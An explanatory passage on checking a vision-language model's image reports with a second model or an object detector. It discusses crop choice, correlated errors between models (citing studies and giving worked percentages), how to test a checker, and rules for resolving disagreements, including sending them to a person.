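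The program must still decide where to crop. Krupinski and Borah's circles suggest choosing places that held the first reader's attention, but a VLM's attention weights aren't the same as a radiologist's gaze. If the first report determines the crops, an object it left out may never get a second look. Dividing the whole image into overlapping crops avoids this, but it takes more computation and creates more chances for a false alarm.

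An object detector doesn't take the first report as input, so the report's wording can't affect its output. It may still have learned from its training photographs that forks appear near plates. It also detects only a limited set of categories, so if it wasn't trained to detect ureteroceles, the lack of a detection isn't evidence that none is present.

None of these checkers is a good defence against a missing or wrong image. If an upload fails and two VLMs receive the same black rectangle, both can describe it. If a hospital sends the wrong patient's scan, both can describe that scan correctly. An ordinary program can confirm that a file arrived and that its patient number matches the request, without interpreting the image.

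### How correlated are models' errors?

VLMs share many expectations, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than it seems. In the tests with altered animals and logos, the average model was right 49.5% of the time, and 77% of its errors gave the usual count. Two models with these rates and independent errors would both give the right count for 24.5% of the pictures and both give the usual, wrong count for about 15%. Ignoring the rare cases where they agree on another number, 38% of their shared answers would be wrong. If both models tend to err on the same pictures, as is likely, the share is higher.

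Measurements also find that models' errors overlap. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. In the same year, Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own. These were mainly tests of text, so they don't show how often two VLMs misread the same image.

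Genpei Zhang's study of blurred pictures found that different VLMs tended to ignore the image on the same questions. Asadi and colleagues' benchmark filtering allows a rough estimate of the overlap. Without the images, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro were wrong on 52%, 50% and 55% of the MMMU-Pro questions. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on 14.5% of the questions, but the actual share was 24.7%. On MicroVQA, the expected and actual shares were much closer, at 21% and 23%. The overlap evidently depends on the questions, and these results concern what models expect from the text, not errors in reading a picture.

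To test a checker directly, researchers could run it and the first model on the same images, without showing the checker the first report, and count how many of the first model's misses the checker catches. A checker with a hit rate of 0.80 may catch 80% of them or only 25%, as in the example where both readers miss 15% of findings. Researchers should also count false alarms and compare the pair with the first model alone at a lower reporting threshold. For invented objects, they would count how many the checker rejects and how many true claims it also rejects.

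The rule for handling disagreements determines which errors the checker can correct. A checker that deletes every claim it can't confirm applies the "both must flag" rule. It reduces inventions but can't restore an omission, and it will delete some true claims. A checker that adds whatever it finds reduces omissions but can't remove an invention, and it will add some false claims. Sending disagreements to a person can reduce both kinds of error if the person looks at the image before reading either model's answer.
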